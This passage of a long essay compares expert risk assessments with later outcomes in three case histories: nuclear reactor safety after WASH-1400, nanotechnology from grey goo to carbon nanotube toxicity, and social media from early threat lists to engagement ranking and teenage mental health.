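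The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the NRC, when licensing reactors, had concentrated on large breaks and paid too little attention to small leaks. The commission's staff reported that regulators had assumed equipment designed for a large break would also cope with a small one. Regulators had also taken WASH-1400 as confirmation that they were doing a good job.

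Regulators neglected the risk that small failures could become serious accidents, despite several warnings. During a dispute over reactor design that began in 1966, General Electric argued that the AEC's list of possible accidents overlooked small mishaps that could become serious. In 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators cut back the emergency cooling but noticed the problem in time. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues told the NRC that its priorities did not reflect what WASH-1400 had found about small leaks and human error.

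Along with its warning, General Electric proposed relying more on better emergency cooling and less on containment. The AEC rejected the proposal, and containment later limited the release of radiation in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Predicted and observed core melts

According to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At Rasmussen's rate of one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, about one core should have melted. Five have melted: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011. That is one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, at the pessimistic end of the team's range. If Rasmussen's rate were correct and melts were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 0.4%.

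Other ways of counting are kinder to the estimate:

| What to count | Reactor-years (rounded) | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melted cores, all power reactors | 20,000 | 1 | 5 |
| Accidents, all power reactors | 20,000 | 1 | 3 |
| Melted cores, water-cooled designs like those in the study | 15,000 | 0.75 | 4 |
| Melted cores, United States | 5,000 | 0.25 | 1 |

Rasmussen's team wrote about American reactors of the 1970s, so the last row is the fairest test of their estimate. At their rate, the chance of at least one American core melt by now would be about 22%, so a single melt is only weak evidence against their estimate. It is stronger evidence against the industry's view that the estimate was 12 times too high, which would put that chance at about 2%.

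The worldwide rows count the three Fukushima reactors separately, but they melted for the same reason and so are hardly independent. Counting accidents instead of reactors gives three, where the estimate predicts one. If the estimate were right, three or more accidents would happen by chance about 8% of the time. The count also depends on the definition of a melt. Including partial melts in older, unusual designs, such as the one at Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966, would raise it.

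Engineers also changed reactors after each accident, so an average over sixty years may overstate today's risk. No power reactor has melted down since 2011, over roughly 6,000 reactor-years. But even at a rate of one meltdown per 4,000 reactor-years, there would be about a 22% chance of seeing none in that time, so the absence of meltdowns is only weak evidence that the risk has fallen. The record is compatible with Rasmussen's figure for the United States and suggests that the figure was too optimistic for the world.

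### Fukushima

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant on Japan's east coast, and the emergency generators started as they should. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high reached the plant, which was designed for one of about 6 metres. It flooded generators and switchgear, and three reactor cores lost cooling and melted. The accidents also made each other worse, as when a hydrogen explosion at one reactor damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to rescue another.

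WASH-1400 calculated the risk for one reactor and multiplied it by the number of reactors. This works for average rates but misses the possibility of several reactors failing together, with one exhausted crew to deal with them all. Rasmussen's team covered tidal waves in a few lines. They called the risk "negligible" because coastal plants had to withstand the largest waves that designers expected, which left out the possibility of larger ones.

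The team was assessing American plants and could hardly have checked the Japanese coast. The Tokyo Electric Power Company, which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant, neglected the flood risk there. In 2008 its own engineers calculated that a tsunami might reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for further study and did not build a higher wall.

### Evacuation and fear

More than 150,000 people left their homes because of the Fukushima accident. Rasmussen's team had modeled evacuation only as a way of reducing radiation doses. They knew that moving people could be dangerous, or at least that others had studied the danger, because their evacuation data came from a 1974 government report called *Evacuation Risks*.

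Fukushima Prefecture attributes over 2,300 deaths to the hardships that followed the disaster, more than the roughly 1,600 that the earthquake and tsunami caused there directly. These hardships included interrupted medical care and months in temporary housing. Some of the people who died had lost their homes to the tsunami, so the nuclear evacuation did not cause all of these deaths. But Nomura and colleagues (2013) followed residents of five nursing homes near the plant and found that their death rate rose to about 2.7 times its earlier level after the evacuation. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has found no health effects among Fukushima residents that it can attribute to radiation.

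Ten Hoeve and Jacobson (2012) estimated that the Fukushima evacuation prevented at most 245 deaths from radiation. If so, the evacuation probably killed more people than it saved. Officials did not know in the first days how much radiation would escape, so getting families out quickly was sensible. Moving frail patients by bus without enough medical staff was much harder to justify.

Chernobyl revealed a harm that WASH-1400 did not count. On 26 April 1986, during a safety test, a power surge destroyed a reactor in Soviet Ukraine that had no Western-style containment. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, predicted up to 4,000 eventual deaths from radiation among the 600,000 most exposed people. Cardis and colleagues (2006) predicted about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe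 by 2065.

The Chernobyl Forum concluded that the accident's largest public health problem was the damage to mental health. People from the affected areas reported anxiety at about twice the rate of comparison groups and were three to four times as likely to report multiple unexplained physical symptoms. The Forum thought that official treatment of them as victims had encouraged them to see themselves as helpless. These effects are difficult to separate from those of the Soviet Union's collapse five years later, but studies after the Three Mile Island accident had also found psychological harm, and the presidential commission found that mental stress was that accident's main effect on health.

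A World Health Organization study group had already met in 1957 to discuss the mental health aspects of peaceful nuclear energy. Rasmussen's team estimated seven kinds of consequence, from early deaths to contaminated land, but did not include psychological harm. In 1983 the US Supreme Court ruled that the NRC did not have to consider psychological harm when deciding whether to restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

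### Waste, weapons and cost

WASH-1400 covered only reactor accidents, so it left out several of the risks people argue about most, including the spread of nuclear weapons and the disposal of waste. These risks were already known. A US government report had warned in 1946 that atomic energy for peace and for bombs depended on much the same work, and by 1957 geologists were advising the Atomic Energy Commission on burying waste.

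American plants now hold more than 90,000 tonnes of spent fuel. The federal government promised to start collecting it by 1998, has nowhere to put it, and has paid the plants' owners over $10 billion in damages. This is a costly political failure, but the stored fuel is not known to have killed any member of the public.

The spread of nuclear weapons could turn out to be far worse. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. However, Miller (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes have not been significantly more likely to acquire weapons, partly because such programmes attract scrutiny. No one has died in an attack with a weapon made this way, so ranking this harm depends on the probability of a future attack, which nobody can estimate well.

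High costs have probably limited nuclear power in the United States more than accidents have. Two reactors at Vogtle in Georgia started operating about seven years late and cost over $30 billion, more than double the original estimate. Accidents have also cost more than Rasmussen's team expected. The team estimated that a one-in-a-billion accident would cause $14 billion in damage, or about $85 billion in today's money. In 2023, the Japanese government estimated that compensation, decontamination and waste storage after Fukushima would cost 15.4 trillion yen, or about $100 billion, excluding the cost of dismantling the plant. The two totals do not cover quite the same things, but Fukushima's cost at least matches that of an accident the team considered nearly impossible.

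### Deaths from the fuels burned instead

WASH-1400 compared reactors mostly with hazards unrelated to generating electricity, such as hurricanes, air crashes and meteorites, and not with coal plants, whose smoke causes heart and lung disease. The information existed, since Lave and Freeburg had compared the health effects of coal, oil and nuclear power in the AEC's journal *Nuclear Safety* in 1973. In 1978 Lewis and colleagues recommended that the government assess the risks of the alternatives to reactors.

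Markandya and Wilkinson (2007) estimated that air pollution in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity generated from coal and about 3 per terawatt-hour from gas. A terawatt-hour is very roughly the electricity 150,000 Europeans use in a year. Using similar rates, Kharecha and Hansen (2013) calculated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths worldwide between 1971 and 2009 and caused about 4,900.

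That result assumes that coal would have supplied nearly all the missing electricity. If gas had done so, the number of deaths prevented would fall to about a tenth, still far more than all reactor accidents so far have caused. The calculation also applies European death rates to the whole world, although filters, population density and general health vary widely.

Estimates of the harm from giving up nuclear power also depend on what people would otherwise have built or kept running. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2019) studied Germany, which sped up the closure of its reactors after Fukushima. They compared the actual power supply with a model in which the reactors stayed open, and estimated that the closures caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Lang (2017) suggested that nuclear power could have prevented up to an additional 9.5 million deaths if costs had kept falling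 and construction had kept accelerating as they did in the 1960s. Few industries sustain such progress for half a century, so this figure is better read as an upper limit.

The most important omission, measured in deaths, was probably the harm from burning coal instead. It is less clear how much of that harm to blame on the way experts assessed reactors. American utilities were already cancelling reactor orders in the mid-1970s, before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected and borrowing had become expensive. A fair comparison with coal in 1975 might have changed some decisions about which plants to build, but it would not have made reactors cheaper.

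## Case history: nanotechnology

People use the word "nanotechnology" for two different technologies, which causes much of the confusion about the risks. One is machines built on the scale of molecules, which the American engineer K. Eric Drexler proposed but nobody has made. The other is the manufacture of very small particles, which companies already put in sunscreen, batteries and tennis rackets.

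A nanometre is a billionth of a metre. Under the European Commission's definition, a material usually counts as a nanomaterial if at least half of its particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. Small particles can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance, partly because they have more surface area for their mass. Cutting a one-centimetre cube into ten-nanometre cubes increases the total surface area from 6 square centimetres to 600 square metres. The added surface makes the material a better catalyst, but it also gives living tissue more to react with.

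### Machines that copy themselves

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build things by putting molecules in place one at a time. An assembler could also build another assembler. If each took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would become about 69 billion after 36 doublings, which would take ten hours. Drexler calculated that in less than two days the copies would outweigh the Earth, if they had not run out of raw materials long before. Machines able to feed on living things might reduce the biosphere to dust. This scenario became known as "grey goo".

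*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey, describes how members of the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, discussed safeguards against the dangers of self-replication throughout the 1990s and issued guidelines in 1999–2000. The wider public heard about the danger mainly from Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In a *Wired* article in April 2000, Joy argued that self-replication made nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics more dangerous than earlier technologies, and that people should give up some lines of research.

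Many chemists thought assemblers were impossible. Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected that a mechanical arm made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to put single atoms where it wanted them. Drexler replied that enzymes and ribosomes have no such arms, yet already build molecules precisely.

In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix changed the scenario in their paper "Safe exponential manufacturing". Self-copying had seemed necessary because it was the obvious way to get from one tiny machine to the trillions that useful production would need. But a factory can also double its capacity by making parts for a second factory. Its machines can stay fixed in place, take purified chemicals through a pipe and receive instructions from an outside computer. A free-living replicator would instead have to move about, find and digest raw materials,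 and carry its own instructions. Those abilities would be hard to engineer and would make the factory less efficient, so a manufacturer would have no reason to add them.

This is a good argument that an accident is unlikely, provided that molecular manufacturing works at all. It doesn't rule out someone building a replicator on purpose, and Phoenix and Drexler wanted to ban anything resembling one. They were more worried about ordinary weapons made cheaply by molecular manufacturing. Drexler complained in *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004) that talk of runaway machines had diverted attention from serious issues, including strategic competition. He was not neutral, since he had started the scare and it had damaged his field's reputation.

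### The British academies' report

In June 2003 the British government asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to look into the benefits and risks of nanotechnology. A working group led by Ann Dowling, a Cambridge engineer, published its conclusions in July 2004 as *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. The report is the field's closest equivalent to the Asilomar statement or the *Reactor Safety Study*, and it covers a much wider range of harms than either.

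| Risk | What the working group concluded |
|---|---|
| Inhaled nanoparticles | The public was very unlikely to breathe in doses like those from polluted air, but some workers might, so employers should keep exposure low |
| Inhaled carbon nanotubes | Their shape resembled that of asbestos fibres, which called for caution, although they tended to clump together instead of floating singly |
| Nanoparticles on the skin | Titanium dioxide did not seem to get through healthy skin, but too little was known about damaged skin |
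| Release into soil and water | Hardly anyone had studied it, so companies should avoid releases as far as possible |
| Exploding powders | Little was known, so factories should keep large quantities out of the air |
| Loss of privacy, military use, unequal access | These concerns deserved research, though few were unique to nanotechnology |
| Self-replicating machines | There was no evidence that anyone would build them in the foreseeable future, so regulators should attend to nearer problems |

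Dowling's group thought most nanotechnology posed no new danger to health. They were concerned about free particles, not those fixed inside a solid object such as a racket. They wanted independent scientists to check nanoparticle ingredients before companies put them in consumer products, and the law to treat the nanoparticle form of a familiar chemical as a new substance.

The experts also asked for a dedicated research centre costing £5–6 million a year, which the government declined to fund. In 2007 the government's own advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, found that it had been spending about £600,000 a year on research into the toxicity and the health and environmental effects of nanomaterials. Britain therefore neglected the risk from inhaled particles for several years, even though it was near the top of the experts' list.

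### Long nanotubes in mice and rats

A carbon nanotube is a sheet of carbon atoms rolled into a cylinder, and a multi-walled one has several cylinders nested inside each other. Long, thin asbestos fibres cause mesothelioma in the membrane around the lungs and abdomen. Immune cells normally swallow and remove foreign particles, but they cannot swallow a fibre longer than themselves, so it stays where it is and the tissue around it remains inflamed.

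In 2008 Craig Poland of the University of Edinburgh and colleagues tested whether long nanotubes would do the same. National Geographic's *Carbon nanotubes could behave like asbestos* describes how they injected two samples of long nanotubes, two of short ones, and both long and short asbestos fibres into the abdominal cavities of mice, then washed out the cavities and examined the fluid. Long fibres of either material caused strong inflammation and granulomas (scar-like clumps of immune cells), while short fibres had little effect.

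Comparing long and short fibres was clever because it suggested that the fibres' length caused the damage, rather than the carbon itself. But the experiment ended after a week, too soon to show whether the inflammation would turn into cancer. The researchers also put the fibres directly into the abdomen, so they could not learn how many a worker would inhale or how many would get through the lungs.

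Other groups did find cancer, but doses varied enormously among the early studies, which are compared in *Toxicology of Nanomaterials*. Poland's mice each received 50 micrograms. In another 2008 study, Takagi and colleagues found mesothelioma in mice given 3,000 micrograms, but the mice had a genetic defect that makes tumours more likely. A third group found no mesothelioma in rats two years after an injection, as Poland's results would have led one to expect, because the nanotubes were shorter than a thousandth of a millimetre. In *Dose-dependent mesothelioma induction by intraperitoneal administration of multi-wall carbon nanotubes*, Takagi, Hirose and colleagues (2012) answered part of the criticism by repeating the work with smaller doses in the same type of mouse. Of 20 animals in each group, 19 developed mesothelioma at 300 micrograms, 17 at 30 and 5 at 3.

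Inhalation tests matter most for workers, but they are expensive. In *Dose–Response Relationships for Lung Tumor and Pleural Mesothelioma Induction*, Maeno, Hojo and colleagues (2026) found only one two-year inhalation study of any carbon nanotube. Rats in that study breathed in a long, stiff type called MWCNT-7 and developed lung tumours but no mesothelioma. Maeno and colleagues sprayed the same material into rats' windpipes once a week for 13 weeks and watched the animals for another 91 weeks. These rats developed both lung tumours and mesothelioma, more often at higher doses, although the lowest dose had no detectable effect on tumours. The lung tumour results were similar to those of the inhalation study when the researchers compared the amounts of material left in the lungs.

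Long, stiff nanotubes can cause cancer in rodents, but other types may be less dangerous. In *Durability and inflammogenic impact of carbon nanotubes compared with asbestos fibres*, Osmond McLeod found that one long type became shorter after ten weeks in simulated lung fluid and then no longer had its asbestos-like effect in mice.

### What scientists and the public feared

In *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (2007), Scheufele, Corley and colleagues put the same questions to 1,015 American adults by telephone and 363 leading nanotechnology researchers by post. Of the seven risks listed, the public was more worried about loss of privacy, terrorism, an arms race, loss of jobs and self-replicating robots. The scientists were more worried about pollution and new health problems.

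This was unusual, because scientists had generally seen less risk than the public in nuclear power and genetically modified food. *Risks and nanotechnology* (Siegrist, Wiek and colleagues, 2007), a smaller Swiss survey, found the usual pattern, with the public more concerned than the experts. It included only 46 experts, who were not chosen at random, so the American result deserves more weight. Neither survey shows whether the experts or the public judged the risks correctly.

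The American figures also cast some doubt on Drexler's complaint about grey goo. According to the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the US government's research programme, only about one in ten members of the public and one in twenty researchers saw "nanobots" as a risk, making it the smallest worry on the list. Newspapers had covered the scenario widely in 2003, but by 2007 most people had either forgotten it or never believed it. Scheufele and colleagues thought a lack of news about health and pollution better explained the public's views, since campaigners and regulators were arguing about those subjects almost unnoticed. In 2006, for example, an environmental group asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate products containing silver nanoparticles. Amazon and another retailer responded by deleting references to nanotechnology from their product descriptions.

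### Rules for nanotubes and titanium dioxide

Most governments regulate nanomaterials under existing laws on chemicals, food and workplaces. The European Union has required cosmetics makers to label nanoparticle ingredients since 2013. Since 2020, it has also required companies that register a chemical to provide separate safety data on its nanoparticle forms.

The law took longer to reflect the evidence linking nanotubes to cancer. In 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classified MWCNT-7 as possibly carcinogenic to humans. In 2024 the European Union classified a group of multi-walled tubes as presumed human carcinogens when inhaled. According to the Nanotechnology Industries Association, a trade body, the EU classification took effect on 1 May 2026. That was almost 22 years after Dowling's group pointed out the resemblance to asbestos.

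Regulators have disagreed about titanium dioxide, a white pigment that manufacturers used for decades in sweets, icing and chewing gum. Some of its particles are smaller than 100 nanometres. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority said it could no longer consider the additive safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The EU banned it from food in 2022 because of this uncertainty, although no one had shown that it had made any consumer ill. Government scientists in Canada and Britain and the international expert committee on food additives reviewed much the same evidence and did not find it convincing.

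In a separate dispute, manufacturers sued after the European Commission classified certain titanium dioxide powders as suspected carcinogens by inhalation in 2019. The EU's General Court annulled the classification in 2022. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in August 2025 because the scientific committee behind the decision had not considered every relevant factor when judging a key study (*The Court of Justice upholds the annulment of the classification of titanium dioxide*, 2025). The judges did not find the dust safe, and their ruling did not affect the food ban. The dispute was not really about nanotechnology, because the classification covered powders with particles up to 10 micrometres across, a hundred times the upper limit for a nanomaterial.

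### Measured harm to people

The best-known deaths blamed on nanoparticles happened in a Chinese factory. In 2009 doctors in Beijing described seven women with severe lung damage who had sprayed a plastic coating in a small room with broken ventilation. Two of them died. The doctors found nanoparticles in their lungs, but the women had also breathed fumes from the heated plastic, and nobody had measured either exposure. Other toxicologists doubted that the particles were to blame. Three years earlier, about a hundred people had reported breathing problems after using a German bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and several went to hospital, but tests later found that the spray contained no nanoparticles.

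Studies of workers have found smaller effects. In *Worse pulmonary function in association with cumulative exposure to nanomaterials*, Squillacioti, Charreau and colleagues (2024) studied 136 workers in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, some of whom handled nanomaterials. They measured how much air each worker could blow out in one second. Workers at the 75th percentile of ten-year exposure had roughly 50 to 110% higher odds of an abnormally low result than those at the 25th, depending on how the researchers measured exposure and which signs of inflammation they allowed for. But only 15 workers had such a result. The researchers also had to estimate ten years of exposure from two to four days of measurements, and most of the associations lost statistical significance when they used twenty-year exposure instead.

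In Taiwan, another team compared 124 workers who handled nanomaterials with 77 who did not. *Club Cells*, a review of occupational lung hazards, reports that after six months a blood test showed more signs of lung damage in the workers who handled nanomaterials. These results are a reason to improve ventilation and keep monitoring workers, but they don't establish that anyone has developed a disease.

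The evidence so far doesn't show whether carbon nanotubes will cause cancer in people. Companies have made them in large amounts only since the 2000s, and battery makers now use thousands of tonnes a year. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, usually appears 20 to 50 years after a person breathes in the fibres. If some workers exposed to nanotubes are going to develop cancer, most would not have it yet.

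### Did the experts miss anything?

So far, early expert assessment of nanotechnology does not appear to have left out the risk that mattered most. Dowling's group identified the risk from inhaled nanotubes, which European regulators now treat as carcinogens, and no larger harm from nanomaterials has appeared that the group left out. Drexler's 1986 warning about grey goo concerned a different technology from the carbon nanotubes tested on mice in 2008, so comparing the two can wrongly suggest that experts overlooked the danger.

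The case is also weak evidence of expert foresight, because there has been no large harm to test the 2004 list against. The asbestos comparison was easy to make because doctors had been treating asbestos victims for decades. Nobody has built the machines that would show whether grey goo was a real danger, so it is not quite a false alarm.

Assessments may yet turn out to have missed a danger from nanotubes that do not look like asbestos. The European cancer classification applies only to tubes at least 30 nanometres thick and 5 micrometres long. Maeno and colleagues point to experiments in which much thinner tubes, tangled like cotton candy, also caused lung tumours when researchers put them into rats' windpipes. Some thicker, straight fibres, which do resemble asbestos, caused no significant increase in tumours.

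## Case history: social media

Nobody had to assess the risks of social networks before they launched. Friendster started in 2002, MySpace in 2003 and Facebook in 2004. By the time experts began to publish lists of risks, MySpace had 114 million visitors a month. Those lists mostly covered what strangers, bullies and criminals might do to users, while most of today's arguments are about ordinary use and the software that decides which posts people see.

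### Two early lists

*Security Issues and Recommendations for Online Social Networks* (2007) lists 15 threats. ENISA, the European Union's network security agency, produced it with eleven contributors from universities, technology companies and its own staff.

| Group | Threats |
|---|---|
| Privacy | Dossiers compiled from profiles; data the operator collects on users' behaviour; face recognition; software that recognises places in photos; tagging by other people; accounts that users cannot fully delete |
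| Security | Spam; viruses and malicious code; services that open several accounts with one weak password |
| Identity | Targeted phishing; strangers who pose as friends; fake profiles |
| Social | Stalking; bullying; corporate espionage |

Some of the evidence came from the antivirus company Sophos, which had made a Facebook profile for a green plastic frog and sent friend requests to 200 people. Of those, 82 shared personal information with the profile.

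The contributors set out to cover privacy and security risks. They listed the effect of ordinary use on people's state of mind among the benefits, citing evidence that Facebook might raise some students' self-esteem and satisfaction with life. They also saw that operators were under commercial pressure to encourage designs that attracted more users and more connections, and thought this helped explain why people accepted strangers as friends. They did not consider whether the same pressure might also make the sites hard to leave.

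In the United States, 50 state attorneys general were concerned about sexual solicitation, bullying and harmful content, and asked how far technology could protect minors online. A task force of 29 organisations, including Facebook, MySpace and Google, published its conclusions in *Enhancing Child Safety and Online Technologies* (Internet Safety Technical Task Force, 2008).

The task force found that bullying, mostly by other minors, was the most frequent threat. TIME's review, *Enhancing Child Safety & Online Technologies*, called this finding surprising, given how widely people feared predators. Cases of sexual exploitation typically involved teenagers who knew they were meeting an adult for sex, although much of that research predated social networks. A child's psychological make-up and family predicted danger better than the sites the child used.

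A US Justice Department abstract describes the Internet Safety Technical Task Force's subject as "harmful contact and content". That phrase does not obviously cover a teenager staying up until 3 a.m. to look at friends' holiday pictures.

### Listed harms that came true

Several of the listed threats became scandals. ENISA's contributors warned about "widgets", small programs by outside developers that ran inside social networks, and wanted operators to disclose what data these programs received. One such program, a personality quiz, later collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. The contributors also recommended limits on bulk downloading of profiles and warned about face recognition. The company Clearview AI later copied billions of photographs from social networks and other websites and sold police a tool for searching them by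 face.

Both early lists were right about many risks, and bullying also persists. *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, cites an Australian government study in which 96% of children aged 10 to 15 used social media. More than half had experienced bullying or similar mistreatment online, and about 14% had experienced grooming behaviour.

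### How ranking for engagement works

Until Facebook introduced the News Feed in September 2006, users had to visit friends' profiles one by one to see what was new. The feed collected these updates on one page. Software selected the stories from the beginning, but it had little data to use because Facebook did not add the "Like" button until February 2009. Later that year, Facebook began sorting the default feed partly by popularity. Twitter and Instagram showed posts mainly in chronological order until 2016.

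A ranked feed starts with all the posts a user could see. For each one, a statistical model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like it, comment on it or share it. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the post with the highest score at the top. It then records what the user does, which improves the next prediction.

In 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published internal documents showing some of the weights Facebook adopted in 2018. A like counted for 1 point, an emoji reaction for 5 and a substantial comment for 30. As an invented example, suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of writing a substantial comment on it. For a provocative political post, the chances are 5% for a like, 4% for an angry emoji and 3% for a substantial comment.

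Holiday photo: 0.20 × 1 + 0.01 × 30 = 0.50

Political post: 0.05 × 1 + 0.04 × 5 + 0.03 × 30 = 1.15

The political post ranks above the photo, even though the user is four times as likely to like the photo. This can happen even if nobody at the company wants users to be angry. Facebook cut the weight of the angry emoji to zero in 2020.

Milli and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's software chose for 806 users with the newest posts from accounts the users followed. Among political posts, 62% of those the software chose expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones. Users did not prefer the political posts the software chose.

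The task force finished its report about six weeks before the Like button appeared. Its members and ENISA's contributors would have had to foresee both the data and how companies would use it, so harm from engagement ranking is best classed as an unknown risk at that time.

### Who had warned earlier

Several kinds of harm that people now blame on the ranking of social media feeds were known or predicted by 2001. In 1998 the psychologist Kimberly Young published a study of people who could not control their internet use. The same year, Kraut and colleagues reported on 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more became slightly lonelier and more depressed. In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein warned that people who filtered their own news would drift towards political extremes. It was also well known that mass media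 could incite killing, because radio had done so in Rwanda in 1994.

Compulsive use, depression and polarisation were therefore neglected risks in 2007. The neglect is partly excusable, because the warnings concerned the internet in general, and most of the bad effects had disappeared when Kraut's team went back to the Pittsburgh families they had studied. Only four years later, in 2011, the American Academy of Pediatrics published a report on social media that discussed internet addiction, lost sleep and "Facebook depression".

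### Effects on politics

Allcott and colleagues (2020) studied the effects of leaving Facebook among about 1,700 American adults who were willing to deactivate their accounts for $102. They paid a random group to stay off for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. This group gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it with friends and family and some watching television alone. They knew less about the news, and their views on political issues became somewhat less polarised, but they disliked the other party about as much as before.

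Around the 2020 election, academics worked with Facebook (now Meta) on much larger experiments. Guess and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned some users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Nyhan and colleagues (2023) cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some Facebook users and also found no measurable effect on attitudes. Allcott and colleagues (2024) repeated the deactivation experiment with about 35,000 people and found little or no effect on polarisation.

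These results are evidence against the idea that ranking quickly makes individuals more extreme. They are much weaker evidence about what ranked feeds do to a country over ten years, because the experiment didn't change everyone else's feeds or the incentives for politicians and newspapers to write posts that spread. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had changed its ranking during the experiment as an emergency measure against misinformation, so the ranked feed used for comparison may have shown less misinformation than usual.

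Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users before the 2024 election. After ten days, feelings towards the other party had shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching users from a time-ordered feed to X's ranked one moved some of their opinions to the right within seven weeks. Switching the ranking off did not reverse the shift, because people kept following the activists they had found through the ranked feed. That could help explain why the 2020 experiments, which switched ranking off, found so little.

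Deliberate manipulation did take place. Facebook told Congress that posts by a Russian propaganda company might have reached 126 million Americans around the 2016 election. But Eady and colleagues (2023) matched survey answers to Twitter feeds and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian accounts. Most of those users were already strongly Republican. The researchers found no meaningful connection between exposure and changes in attitudes or votes.

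### Myanmar

In August 2017 Myanmar's army began killing civilians from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and burning their villages. More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. Investigators appointed by the UN Human Rights Council called an estimate of 10,000 deaths conservative.

Most people online in Myanmar used the internet mainly through Facebook. Officials, monks and soldiers used it to describe the Rohingya as vermin or invaders, and military staff ran pages disguised as celebrity fan sites. In their 2018 report, UN investigators called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" and its response slow and ineffective. Their chairman, Marzuki Darusman, told reporters that social media had played a "determining role".

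The full report was more careful about cause and effect. Facebook had not given the investigators figures on the spread of hate speech in Myanmar, and they recommended an independent study of how far posts had led to violence. An army that planned these attacks might have carried them out without Facebook. But evidence from elsewhere makes some effect plausible. Müller and Schwarz (2021) found that when hostility to refugees increased on German Facebook pages, attacks on refugees rose most in towns with many Facebook users. This connection largely disappeared during local internet or Facebook outages.

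Facebook neglected the risk that people would use its site to incite violence in Myanmar, although activists and researchers had been warning it since 2013. In 2014 a false rape accusation that spread on the site set off riots in Mandalay in which two people died. Reuters found that in early 2015 the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. In 2018 Facebook agreed that it had not done enough.

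### The dispute over teenagers

In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that smartphones and social media caused an epidemic of mental illness among young people. The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2010 to 29% in 2021. Haidt thinks heavy use deprives teenagers of sleep and time with friends, and makes girls in particular compare themselves with others all day. He also argues that studies of individuals miss much of the harm. A girl who quits Instagram on her own loses contact with the friends who stay on it, but if her whole school quit, the students might be happier.

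One study comes close to testing that last idea. Facebook spread gradually across American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Braghieri and colleagues (2022) compared students at colleges that had just received it with students at colleges still waiting, and found that its arrival worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. They suspect the cause was unfavourable comparison with other students. Nearly all these colleges got Facebook before it had a News Feed, so engagement ranking is very unlikely to have caused the harm. The harm already existed when ENISA's contributors drew up their list, but nobody had measured it.

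Sceptics such as the psychologist Candice Odgers reply that most of the evidence is correlational, and that unhappy teenagers may go online more. Orben and Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Haidt objects that this figure combines girls with boys and social media with television. For girls and social media alone, he puts the correlation at roughly 0.15 to 0.20, which would account for 2 to 4% of the variation.

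A small average effect can still matter when nearly everyone is exposed. If scores follow a bell curve and 12% of girls are above the threshold for depression, worsening everyone's mood by the 0.085 standard deviations found at the colleges would raise the share to about 14%. The increase would represent a great many girls, but going from 12% to 29% would take a shift of about 0.6 standard deviations, seven times as large. Haidt's supporters can reply that today's teenagers start younger and use the services for far longer than students did in 2005, though opponents can point out that part of the rise may reflect greater willingness to report symptoms.

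A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded in a December 2023 report that it did not show social media changing adolescents' health across the whole population. The committee accepted that social media could harm some individuals and help others. Newer studies have not settled the matter. Nagata and colleagues (2025) followed nearly 12,000 American children and found that those whose use increased had more depressive symptoms a year later, while depressive symptoms did not predict greater use. Cheng and colleagues (2025) followed 25,000 pupils in Greater Manchester and found that heavier use did not predict later symptoms.

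Papers published in 2026 also describe the associations found so far as small or inconsistent. Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, cite reviews of reviews that found only small associations. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, an Australian cohort study, attributes some of the inconsistency to early research that counted hours of "screen time" without recording what teenagers were doing. Risk seems to depend more on a teenager's vulnerability, harmful or amplified content and compulsive use, according to Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026), in *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*.

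Xiao and colleagues (2025) studied about 4,300 American children and found that those who increasingly felt unable to put social media or their phones down had two to three times the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Total screen time made no clear difference. The compulsive use could have caused the distress or resulted from it.

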